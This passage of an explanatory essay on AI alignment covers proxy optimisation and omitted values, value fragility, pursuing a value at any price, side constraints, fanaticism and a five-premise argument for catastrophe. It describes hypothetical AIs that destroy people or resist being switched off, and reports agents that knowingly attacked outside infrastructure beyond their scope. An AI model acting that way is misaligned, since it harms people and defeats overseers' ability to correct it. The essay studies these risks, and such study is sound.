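| Harder optimisation | 49 | 1 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| Harder still | 49.9 | 0.1 | 7.82 | 3.21 |

At first the system draws on the unspent budget, and the proxy and the true value both rise by 2.77. Someone who watched only this stage would think the proxy was perfect. Once the budget runs out, the system can increase the goods the proxy counts only by taking from those it leaves out.

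True value falls fastest relative to the proxy's gain when the proxy is near its maximum. As each counted good rises from 40 to 49 units, the proxy gains 0.41 and true value loses 4.20. From 49 to 49.9 units, the proxy gains less than 0.04 and true value loses another 4.57. With x units of each counted good, the omitted goods lose value x/(50 − x) times as fast as the proxy gains it. This ratio is 4 at 40 units, 49 at 49 units and 499 at 49.9 units. True value drops below its starting level when the counted goods pass about 47.9 units each. A system that stopped at 40 units, 80% of the maximum, would come close to the best possible true value of 12.88, which requires 25 units of each good.

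Leaving values out of an objective causes harm differently from the random errors discussed earlier. In the equation M = G + ξ, the error ξ is the negative of the value of the omitted goods. It contains no noise and is largest where those goods are scarcest, so selecting for a high proxy score also favors outcomes where they are scarce.

### When omission is ruinous

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this happens in general. It treats the situation as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) has to act through another (the agent) whose aims differ. In the model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world, and the principal's utility U increases with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible. It works like a budget, because raising any attribute uses up part of what the constraint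 allows. Each attribute has a minimum. The agent's proxy depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to optimise only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find an eventual loss of utility whichever two attributes the designers choose.

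The best ranking in this example has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. The ranking that scores highest on the proxy has about 7.1 of each counted attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The loss gets no larger because squares also grow as values fall below zero, so making diversity negative would use up attention instead of freeing it. In the general model, lowering an attribute always frees resources, and the loss can be much larger.

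Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent's changes settle at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the agent would not have finished. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable.

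Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy leads to disaster. For any level of utility u, however low, if an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum, optimising the proxy takes utility below u, or at least keeps bringing it back down to about u. This is guaranteed for every incomplete proxy that increases with the attributes it includes, and for every method of optimisation, if and only if the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set for every u. Roughly, compactness means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

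The proof starts from a state with the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the agent can raise the score by taking a little from an omitted attribute and adding a little to a counted one. The new state scores higher than every state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore ends up in a state with utility below u.

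Compactness follows from some fairly ordinary assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The states form a compact set if each attribute's sensitivity never increases and goes to zero as the attribute grows, if utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, and if raising an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit. Sensitivity falls when an attribute has diminishing returns or when each additional unit takes more resources. Designers can also build diminishing returns into an AI's own objective. In the budget example, a good's sensitivity is 1 divided by the number of units. If true value were the total number of units, moving units from one good to another would not reduce it, and the theorem would not apply.

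The outcome depends just as much on how low the omitted attributes can go. If a law guaranteed 5 units of each omitted good in the budget example, the counted goods would stop at 45 units each and true value would stop at 10.83, above the starting value of 9.21. Any guarantee above about 2.1 units would leave people better off than at the start. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every incomplete objective ends in disaster.

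The model also assumes that having more of one attribute never makes it possible to have more of another, which excludes goods that help produce one another. A recommender that made its users miserable might lose them and the revenue they bring, so maximizing revenue would give their contentment some protection. Real systems often have this kind of protection, but it lasts only as long as the system needs the omitted good to produce the counted one.

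### Two remedies

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among those who discuss limiting how strongly an AI optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper analyses two other remedies. For these, it also assumes that utility is concave and the constraint convex, which roughly means that each additional unit of something valued adds no more utility than the last and requires no fewer resources.

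One remedy is to keep the agent from changing any omitted attribute. In the budget example, the counted goods would then stop at 40 units each, and true value would stop at 11.98. Every gain in the proxy would be a real gain, because the omitted attributes would stay the same. But the agent would have to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down, which is why the proxy was incomplete. Researchers have tried penalising large changes to the world in general instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

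The other remedy is for a person to update the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against an agent that wastes resources, because it could wipe out diversity while raising revenue only a tiny amount, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces omitted attributes only to increase counted ones. They prove that true utility rises if the person always chooses the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a small increase would currently help most, and the agent takes small enough steps between updates.

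The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before utility reaches its maximum. It also holds only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react, and doesn't interfere when they change its objective.

Combining the two remedies reaches the maximum. At each update, the person picks the attributes that affect true value most and least per unit, and the agent trades one against the other while keeping the rest fixed. In the budget example, which starts from 40, 40, 10 and 10 units, the first round brings one plentiful good and one scarce good to 25 units each. The second round does the same for the remaining pair, which brings true value to its maximum of 12.88.

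Updating the objective is more realistic than specifying a complete one, because the person never has to list everything they value in advance. But they do have to notice which value is running short. This is hardest for values like community well-being, which designers leave out because they are difficult to measure.

### Whether value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human values reliably and in detail. He thinks success would look like a future full of strange beings with pleasures that nobody today could understand, and that without human values the future would be dull and pointless.

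Yudkowsky starts from the premise that several human values are each indispensable. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, so it replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but not their connection to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, although Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He says losing some other values would do less damage. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important values, and says the future would lose most of its expected value without any one of them.

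The budget example has this structure because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and a product is zero if any factor is zero. But diminishing returns alone don't make every good indispensable. If true value were the sum of the square roots of the four quantities, giving everything to the counted pair would raise it from 12.6 to 14.1, leaving people better off than they began, though well short of the maximum of 20. Yudkowsky therefore needs his chosen values to work like factors in a product. This is plausible for consciousness, since a pleasure that nobody feels may be worth nothing. It is less clear for boredom, because some people think endless repeated bliss would be very good.

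Yudkowsky also argues that other minds need not share these values. Exploring is useful to any intelligent mind, but he expects a system maximising something else to explore only as much as helps it find good options, and then to repeat the best one it has found. Human boredom goes beyond this, because evolution gave people a desire for novelty for its own sake. He adds that a superintelligent mind would not come to see its goals as worthless and rewrite them, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had.

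This supports his claim that nothing would bring the lost values back. Valuable things exist because someone who values them creates them, so if nobody with power values novelty, nobody will restore it. This part of the argument is strong, but it applies only once nobody who holds the lost value has any influence.

Yudkowsky sometimes extends the claim from missing values to small errors. He has written that as someone changes an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI creates from it "falls off rapidly". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument for this in his essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart. If a slightly wrong utility function stopped correlating with the right one under extreme optimisation, the outcome that scored highest on it would be worth about as much as a random arrangement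 of matter, which is almost nothing.

Carlsmith warns that this argument is not airtight, because it would need an account of when and why the correlation breaks down. The theorems about heavy tails describe one such case, but two value functions can differ slightly without meeting the theorems' assumptions.

Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile?* argues that the usual examples of objectives that go wrong are misleading because each leaves out an entire value. Grace compares leaving out consciousness to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Machine-learning systems trained on examples produced much better faces than any written description would, and she expects that they would also learn human values much more closely than anyone could write them down. She thinks even a written description might come close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.

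The budget example partly supports her. If the proxy gives each omitted good a tenth of its proper weight instead of none, the allocation that maximizes the proxy has about 45.5 units of each counted good and 4.5 of each omitted one. True value is then 10.66, which is higher than at the start. With a hundredth of the proper weight, it falls to 6.40. A value that a system has learned roughly can therefore be much safer than one it lacks entirely. This is true only because the proxy has diminishing returns in each good. If the proxy were a weighted sum of units, the goods with smaller weights would get nothing, and a slight error in the weights would be as bad as leaving a good out.

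A reader of Grace's essay replied that any maximiser would find and exploit the bugs in its model of human morality. This is a serious problem for the comparison with faces, because a system that generates typical faces produces outputs similar to its training data, whereas a search for the highest "face score" may produce something that isn't a face.

Grace's other objection is that Yudkowsky's argument assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If people can keep correcting AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than the systems gain influence. She points out that laws and social pressure already restrain corporations, political processes and individuals whose aims conflict with broad human values. How fragile value is therefore depends on the kind of error, how hard a system optimises, and whether anyone can still correct it.

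### Other people's values

Carlsmith's main criticism is that the argument for fragility proves too much. It doesn't specify how different two sets of values must be before they diverge under extreme optimisation. If slight errors in values are enough to ruin the future, each person has reason to fear a future shaped by anyone else's values. People would be "paperclippers" to one another, an AI safety term that comes from an imagined AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

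Carlsmith gives examples of how this could happen. Some of his friends approve of endlessly repeating the best experience, or of living in a machine that simulates a good life, and Yudkowsky treats both as ways of losing nearly all value. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, agree on most practical questions with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that follow the same route through familiar territory before ending up on opposite sides of the map. Selfishness creates a more ordinary conflict, since Bob and Sally may want the same good things, each for themselves.

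The logic even applies to a single person over time. Someone whose values shift slightly after reading a book would have reason to distrust their future self. This is the deeper atheism of the essay's title, in which a person trusts nobody with great power except their present self. Carlsmith presents this view as where some common arguments about AI lead if nobody qualifies them. He doesn't hold it himself, and thinks a great many people would use such power to create something much better than paperclips.

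A defender of fragility might reply that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, because they share a biology and much of their upbringing and so start closer to each other than to an AI. Carlsmith calls this a strong, convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. It also conflicts with Yudkowsky's argument about AI that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so a mind reflecting on its values could settle on any of a huge number of consistent ones. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to people too.

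Another reply is that many people care about others getting what they want. If Alice gives some weight to Bob's wishes, a future optimised for her values includes something for Bob, even if she doesn't share his tastes. Even if everyone wanted food only for themselves, they could all support a system that fed everybody. This reply seems stronger than the appeal to agreement, because it doesn't require people to value the same things. But it depends on Alice still caring about Bob when she gains enormous power, and caring enough to devote the necessary resources to what he wants.

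Carlsmith shifts attention from values to the balance of power. People have never shared a single utility function, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and other people's strength stop any one person from imposing their values on everyone else. A reader of his essay added that if every powerful newcomer with different values made things worse for those already here, ordinary population growth would be bad for them too, which seems wrong. Carlsmith still warns that having many AI systems instead of one does not solve the problem, because people are likely to fare badly if all the systems are indifferent to them and hold nearly all the power.

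Any explanation of why the argument fails for people may also help with AI. If the differences between people's values are mild enough to remain tolerable under strong optimisation, some errors in an AI's values may be too. If people's selfish wants can be satisfied, designers can ask whether an AI's could be as well. These possibilities undermine the claim that an AI's values must be exactly right, because no other person's values would meet that standard either. They don't show that any particular AI is safe, since its values may differ from people's far more than people's values differ from each other's.

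### Whether there is a true value function to miss

Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, objects to Goodhart's law as usually stated, which compares a proxy with some set of true values. Steiner argues that no such set exists inside people. A human being is a physical system that behaves like an agent only under certain conditions. Anyone inferring a person's values must first make choices, such as which atoms count as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. Different choices lead to different values, and nothing in the person's brain determines which choice is right. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* expresses a similar doubt when it calls the true objective behind crime-prediction models "purported".

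If Steiner is right, the G in M = G + ξ has no single value, and neither does the error. It would then make no sense to demand that an AI's values match human values exactly, because human values would not be exact. The deeper atheism would lose much of its force for the same reason. It assumes that each person has a precise utility function from which everyone else's differs, but even a person's own values would not be that precise.

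The argument about omitted values still holds in a weaker form, because some outcomes are bad on every reasonable interpretation of what people want. Suppose these interpretations differ in how much weight they give the omitted goods in the budget example. Moving from 40 units of counted goods and 10 of omitted goods to 49.9 and 0.1 makes things worse on any interpretation that gives the omitted goods more than about a twentieth of the weight of the counted goods. The interpretations can still disagree about which allocation is best. Equal weights favour 25 units of each, while giving the omitted goods a quarter of the weight of the counted goods favours 40 and 10. People can therefore recognise that an objective has left out something important without first settling what they ultimately value.

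Updating the proxy also remains useful, because people only need to notice what is running short now, not have a complete theory of what they want. But if, as Steiner objects, what people say they value depends on when and how they are asked, a system that influences the questions can also influence the answers. Their approval would then be weaker evidence that the system had left their other values intact.

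## What it means to pursue a value at any price

The proxy in the budget example gives the omitted goods no weight, so the system never has a reason to stop taking from them. An agent that cares about other things may still give them all up for one value it favours. Whether it does depends on its price, which is the amount of other values it would give up for one more unit of the favoured one. An agent pursues a value at any price if no loss of other values would make it stop.

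The AI systems that people fear can naturally be described as relentlessly optimising something at any price. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, uses similar wording. He writes that people who expect AI to cause human extinction would be right to worry if intelligence were "the relentless, 'rational' maximization of some measurable quantity", which he denies. The quoted phrase describes how hard an agent tries and in which direction, but not what it would sacrifice along the way, which is the price.

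### Infinite, fixed and falling prices

Let x be the amount of the favoured value, y the amount of everything else the agent cares about, and U(x, y) a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent's price is then

(∂U/∂x) / (∂U/∂y)

If U = 0.01x + y, for example, the price is 0.01, so the agent would give up one unit of y (its other values) for 100 units of x (the favoured value).

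Putting all other values on one scale is a simplification. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that someone buying an ordinary product could not say whether sustainability matters one and a half times or three times as much as safety. But an agent's choices can reveal roughly what it would give up, even if nobody has written the weights down.

Suppose several agents like paperclips. Each starts with no paperclips and 100 units of everything else it cares about.

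An absolute agent prefers any outcome with more paperclips and uses its other values only to break ties. It would accept any loss in those other values for one more paperclip. Ties almost never occur in practice, because nearly any resource could slightly raise the expected number of paperclips, so the other values almost never affect its choices.

A fixed-price agent will always give up 0.01 units of other values for another paperclip. A falling-price agent also starts at 0.01, but gives up less as its paperclips accumulate. If it has x paperclips, its price might fall slowly, as 0.01/(1 + x/1,000), or quickly, as 0.01/(1 + x/1,000)². Adding up the price over N paperclips gives the most each agent would sacrifice for them, which is 0.01N for the fixed price, 10 × ln(1 + N/1,000) for the slowly falling price, and 10 × (1 − 1/(1 + N/1,000)) for the quickly falling one. No agent can give up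 more than the 100 units it has.

| Paperclips on offer | Absolute agent | Fixed price | Slowly falling price | Quickly falling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 24 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 69 | just under 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | just under 10 |

The fixed-price agent would give up everything else for 10,000 paperclips. A lower price only raises the number required. At a price of one billionth of a unit per paperclip, 100 billion paperclips would be enough. Once the possible gains are large enough, an agent with a modest price behaves like one that pursues paperclips at any price.

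An agent may still give up everything for paperclips even if it will give up less for each additional one. If that amount falls slowly, the total it will give up grows logarithmically, without limit, and it gives up everything at about 22 million paperclips. If the amount falls quickly, the agent never gives up more than 10 units, however many paperclips it could get. An agent will avoid total sacrifice at every scale only if the most it would give up for an unlimited amount of the favoured value is less than what it has to lose.

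The difference also appears when the agents can trade a little at a time. If one unit of other values can make 1,000 paperclips, the fixed-price agent converts all 100 units, since every trade is as good as the last. The agent with the quickly falling price stops at about 2,200 paperclips, which use up 2.2 units. If better technology makes a million paperclips from each unit, the fixed-price agent still converts everything. The other agent stops at 99,000 paperclips, which use up only 0.1 units, so greater capability reduces the damage it does.

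When only one paperclip is on offer, the three agents that would give up only a finite amount for a paperclip make the same choice. Someone who tested them with small trades could not tell which would give up everything in a large one.

### Traits that often go with it

*Don't over-optimize things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of pursuing speed at any price. Alice, a busy executive, asks her assistant Bob to get her to a meeting in a nearby city "as fast as possible". A taxi would take 90 minutes. Bob finds a helicopter that takes 65, then a driver who will ignore the speed limit and take 60. Combining the two takes 57 minutes, and landing the helicopter without permission cuts the trip to under 55. Finally, he considers a private jet that uses the street as a runway, and a skydiving instructor to jump with Alice onto the hotel roof. The helicopter saves 25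 minutes over the taxi, but each later step saves only a few more and adds expense, lawbreaking or danger.

If Bob had been willing to give up only so much for each minute saved, he would have stopped early. This would have protected Alice even if he still aimed only at speed and understood her wishes no better. The essay blames his imperfect understanding of what she wants, but that is only part of the problem.

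Pursuing a value at any price is therefore different from having a wrong target, and from three other traits that people may confuse with it. Each can occur without the others.

| Trait | With a limit on what the agent will sacrifice | Pursuit at any price without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | A programmer pads code to earn more, but stops when it gets tedious | A doctor rightly wants to cure a disease, and would kill any number of healthy people to do it |
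| High capability | A government could seize its neighbour's oil, but buys it instead | A collector would give up anything for rare stamps, but has little money or influence |
| Persistence | A climber attempts a summit nine times, and turns back whenever a storm comes | A man would give anything to recover a lost ring, but stops looking because he thinks it is gone for good |
| Reward hacking | A pupil copies homework to save effort, but would not risk expulsion | An athlete keeps to the rules, but trains until she has ruined her health |

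The traits can still make each other more likely. Heylighen argues that the more strongly someone pushes a system to maximise one value, the more likely the system is to exploit loopholes. Observers may also struggle to tell from a single episode which traits are present. According to *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, OpenAI agents reportedly recognised that an attack on outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope". They carried on anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same.

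The agents were certainly persistent, and they were willing to go outside their instructions to finish the task. But a single choice shows only that they would give up at least that much, not that they would have accepted any loss. To find out whether they would, someone would have to offer them ways of succeeding that required larger and larger sacrifices and see whether they ever refused.

### Paperclips, suffering and truth

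The standard example of pursuit at any price is the paperclip maximiser, the imagined AI behind the term "paperclippers". *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, credits Yudkowsky with the idea, while Agüera y Arcas credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in 2003. The AI destroys people because their bodies contain atoms it can use and because they might switch it off, not because it hates them.

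People also disagree about what the paperclip example should teach. Many readers think someone told the AI to make paperclips and forgot to mention everything else. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal workings settled on one that looks arbitrary to people. The new name, "squiggle maximiser", avoids the suggestion that anyone asked for paperclips. The two readings differ on where the wrong target came from, but in both the AI would sacrifice anything else to get more of it.

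A target does little harm if an agent won't sacrifice everything else for it. An agent that likes paperclips, but quickly becomes less willing to give up other things for more of them, leaves nearly everything else alone. Even a good target is dangerous if it is the only thing an AI wants. Multicore and colleagues point out that an AI that wanted only to eliminate cancer could do so by instantly vaporising everyone.

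Heylighen objects that a paperclip maximiser could not be very intelligent. An agent that judged every step only by its effect on one final goal would have too many possibilities to consider. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns give some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. A paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle would have to plan for termites, sunspots, burrowing rodents and countless other things. People avoid this problem because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks language models acquire something similar from human writing.

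This shows that no agent can find the best possible plan, but an agent can pursue a value at any price without one. Chess programs beat the best human players after examining a tiny fraction of the possible move sequences. An agent could likewise use rules of thumb to find good plans and still accept any loss for more paperclips. Heylighen is more convincing when he argues that an ordinary language model, asked for an efficient paperclip factory, would not suggest feeding people into it, because the idea is so alien to the texts it learned from. But he also warns against forcing a model to maximise one value, so his reassurance depends on developers not doing that.

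Almost everyone wants less suffering, but that goal becomes dangerous when an agent pursues nothing else. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. A ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have to use it. Giving happiness some weight prevents this only in some worlds. If a unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, the ruler still destroys any world with more than a tenth as much suffering as happiness.

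An absolute agent that minimizes suffering would not stop even if suffering reached zero, the lowest it can go. There would always be some chance of suffering returning, and the agent would use everything it had to make that chance smaller.

An AI that valued truth above all else could still harm people. It may sound safer because people tend to assume that virtues come together, so that an AI that cared about truth would also be kind, according to *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article suggests replacing the word "truth" with any concrete measure of it that a superintelligent system might optimise. If the measure were the number of questions answered, the system would have reason to turn cities into computers and people into experimental subjects. Multicore and colleagues suggest that a system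 with a single mathematical conjecture to settle might convert all available matter into processors.

### A person who will never torture

Refusing to torture anyone, whatever the gain, is different from pursuing a value at any price, though the two seem alike. The difference rests on a distinction the philosopher Robert Nozick drew in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) between goals and side constraints. A goal is an outcome that an agent tries to bring about, such as a world with as little torture as possible. A side constraint is a limit on what the agent itself may do, such as never torturing anyone.

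Suppose torturing one person is the only way to prevent someone else from torturing five. A person whose overriding goal is to minimise torture will torture the one, but a person with a constraint against torturing will refuse. The formula for price describes how an agent ranks outcomes, so it applies to the goal. The constraint removes some acts from the agent's options, and the agent uses its other values to choose among the rest.

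This makes the constraint much less demanding. A person can fully comply with it while spending the day gardening, and everyone can comply at the same time. Gaining power doesn't increase what the constraint requires of a person. Someone who wanted to minimise torture at any price could never rest while any remained, and might put the whole population under surveillance to find it.

Heylighen uses the term "absolute values" for both kinds of rule. His examples include that parents should always care for their children and that they should never sexually abuse them. A parent can follow the second rule perfectly, but following the first without limit would take everything the parent has. "Truth above all else" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean never lying, which is a constraint, or discovering as much as possible, which might lead a system to lie to people who want to close its laboratories.

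The First Law of Robotics, by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, combines a constraint with a goal. A robot may not injure a human being, which is a constraint, or through inaction allow one to come to harm, which is a goal. The Second Law requires obedience to human orders, except where they conflict with the First. A powerful enough robot that followed these laws literally would never obey ordinary orders, because someone is always in danger somewhere and it could be helping them.

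Keeping a constraint can also have very bad consequences. If torturing one person were the only way to save a city, someone with an absolute constraint against torture would let the city die. Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". If they don't, they aren't absolute, because someone who accepts them would still break them to prevent a great enough harm.

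In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith describe a further difficulty, which arises when an act's outcome is uncertain. A rule that forbids any act with some chance of killing an innocent person forbids driving to work. If the rule instead allows risks below a threshold, it may permit each of two acts but forbid doing both, because their combined risk exceeds the threshold.

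Designers can also turn a constraint into a goal by mistake. A system told to minimise the probability that it will ever torture anyone might imprison everyone who could order it to do so. To work as Nozick intended, the rule has to exclude torture from the actions the system chooses among, without also giving it the task of controlling the future.

### Whether the right value should have a limit

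A defender of unlimited pursuit can reply that the agents in these examples care about only part of what matters. If a value included everything worth having, with the right weights, any loss of friendship, freedom or knowledge would count against the total. Maximising such a value would never do more harm than good by its own standard, and stopping early would leave the world worse than it could be.

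This reply is persuasive when the value is saving lives. The millionth person saved has as much to lose as the first, even if we readily accept that the millionth paperclip matters less than the first. Suppose an agent valued lives the way the agent with the quickly falling price values paperclips. After saving 99,000 people, it would refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of saving everyone on Earth and a 1% chance of losing all 99,000.

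The same reasoning becomes alarming on a larger scale. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ human lives, most of them simulated on computers. Agüera y Arcas objects that with so many lives at stake, concern for the few billion people alive today could never rule out any means of securing that future. Even a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of securing those lives would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than a hundred million times the present population. Bostrom has since written that he isn't a utilitarian of any kind.

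Philosophers call this kind of conclusion fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He defines it roughly as the claim that for any certain good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the certain good. In his example, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly use it to prevent one death from malaria. The donor could instead fund speculative research that will almost certainly achieve nothing, but has a tiny chance of letting blissful lives continue for an immense time in the far future. If fanaticism is true, funding the research is better as long as the possible benefit is large enough.

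The fixed-price agent is fanatical if it maximises expected value. It would give up everything else for a one-in-a-billion chance at a little over 10 trillion paperclips. The agent with the quickly falling price would give up at most a hundred-millionth of a unit for a one-in-a-billion chance at any number of paperclips.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that avoiding fanaticism also has a drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the length of life by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has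 less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and will almost certainly die at once.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, which means giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of something enormous. It may be timid, which means allowing someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The fixed-price agent is reckless, and the agent with the quickly falling price is timid. A designer who prefers the timid agent must therefore accept that it will sometimes turn down very good gambles.

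Wilkinson adds that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to accept that what is best depends on distant events their choice doesn't affect. If the value of another happy life depends on how many there have already been, a person choosing between charities might first need to know how well people lived in ancient India. This seems absurd for a human donor but may be tolerable for an AI system, especially if the alternative is a system that would gamble everything people have.

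Fanaticism in this sense is a way of ranking outcomes and gambles. It is compatible with side constraints, which limit what an agent may do to bring about the best outcome. Someone could agree with Wilkinson that the research is better and still refuse to steal the money for it.

Another reply is that the right value might deserve unlimited pursuit, but probably nobody can be sure which value that is. An agent that thinks it might be wrong has reason to preserve what is important according to other views, particularly things that nobody could rebuild. Waiting to learn more might then do little harm compared with an irreversible mistake.

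Doubt alone doesn't prevent fanaticism. Suppose an agent gives 99% credence to ordinary morality and 1% to a view on which only the 10⁵⁸ possible future lives matter. If it multiplies each view's values by its credence in that view and adds them up, the future lives still count for 10⁵⁶ lives and outweigh everyone alive. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider rescaling competing moral theories so that each has the same variance across the available options, which prevents a theory from winning just by attaching huge numbers to its outcomes. The agent then needs a limit on any one theory's influence, as well as doubt about which theory is true. Joe Carlsmith gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on doubt. An agent sure of its own values may still owe decent treatment to those with different ones.

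*Culture in the Code* (2026) challenges the defender's assumption that the right value is something to maximise. On its account, justice consists in putting competing claims in the right order, so it isn't a quantity that an agent could keep increasing. The defender can answer that some arrangements are still more just than others, and an agent should choose the most just one available. But if that arrangement gives each person's claims their due, choosing it rules out sacrificing any claim without limit.

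## The argument from growing capability to catastrophe

An agent that pursues an incomplete objective at any price does little harm while it is weak, like the stamp collector with little money. The argument that growing capability turns such an agent into a catastrophe has five premises:

1. The system's objective leaves out or distorts some of what people want.
2. The system maximises that objective over outcomes in the world, instead of following habits or rules.
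3. It is capable enough to bring about outcomes near the proxy's extreme.
4. Outcomes near that extreme are catastrophic for people.
5. Nobody corrects or stops the system in time.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of catastrophe by this route at about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. So people who find every premise fairly plausible can still disagree widely about the conclusion.

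### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that nobody should count on a very intelligent system to notice the gaps in its objective and adopt a better one. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent could use to cure diseases or to count grains of sand.

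Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are moral facts. Perhaps anyone who fully grasped those facts would act on them, but a system might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

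Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, not about which goals training tends to produce. It means we can't count on intelligence alone to supply what an objective leaves out, but it doesn't show that the objective will be bad. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with human values. He wrote this before language models, which learn a lot about human values from text but aren't necessarily motivated by them.

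Another objection, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, is that arbitrary goals are possible but would not survive competition. Selection would favour systems that value intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and its rivals do not have to do this work. Humans supposedly show the same pattern. Evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing, yet people use contraception and study abstract mathematics.

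Even if this objection is right, it offers people little comfort. A system that valued its own capability above everything would have at least as much use for energy, matter and computers as a paperclip maximiser would, and its objective would likewise omit human welfare. An arbitrary goal may also be only a small disadvantage, since a paperclip maximiser can do research for as long as research is useful. Selection also requires competitors, and a system with an arbitrary goal might gain control once and then prevent rivals from arising. Defenders of the objection answer that such a system would still have to watch for threats, repair itself and control its successors. These tasks give it a reason to stay intelligent, but no obvious reason to drop its goal.

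### How much a safe objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* tries to show mathematically that people cannot realistically supply a safe objective in advance. The paper is about consequentialist objectives, which score an outcome regardless of how the agent achieved it. Deontological objectives instead score the agent's actions, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because they let a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

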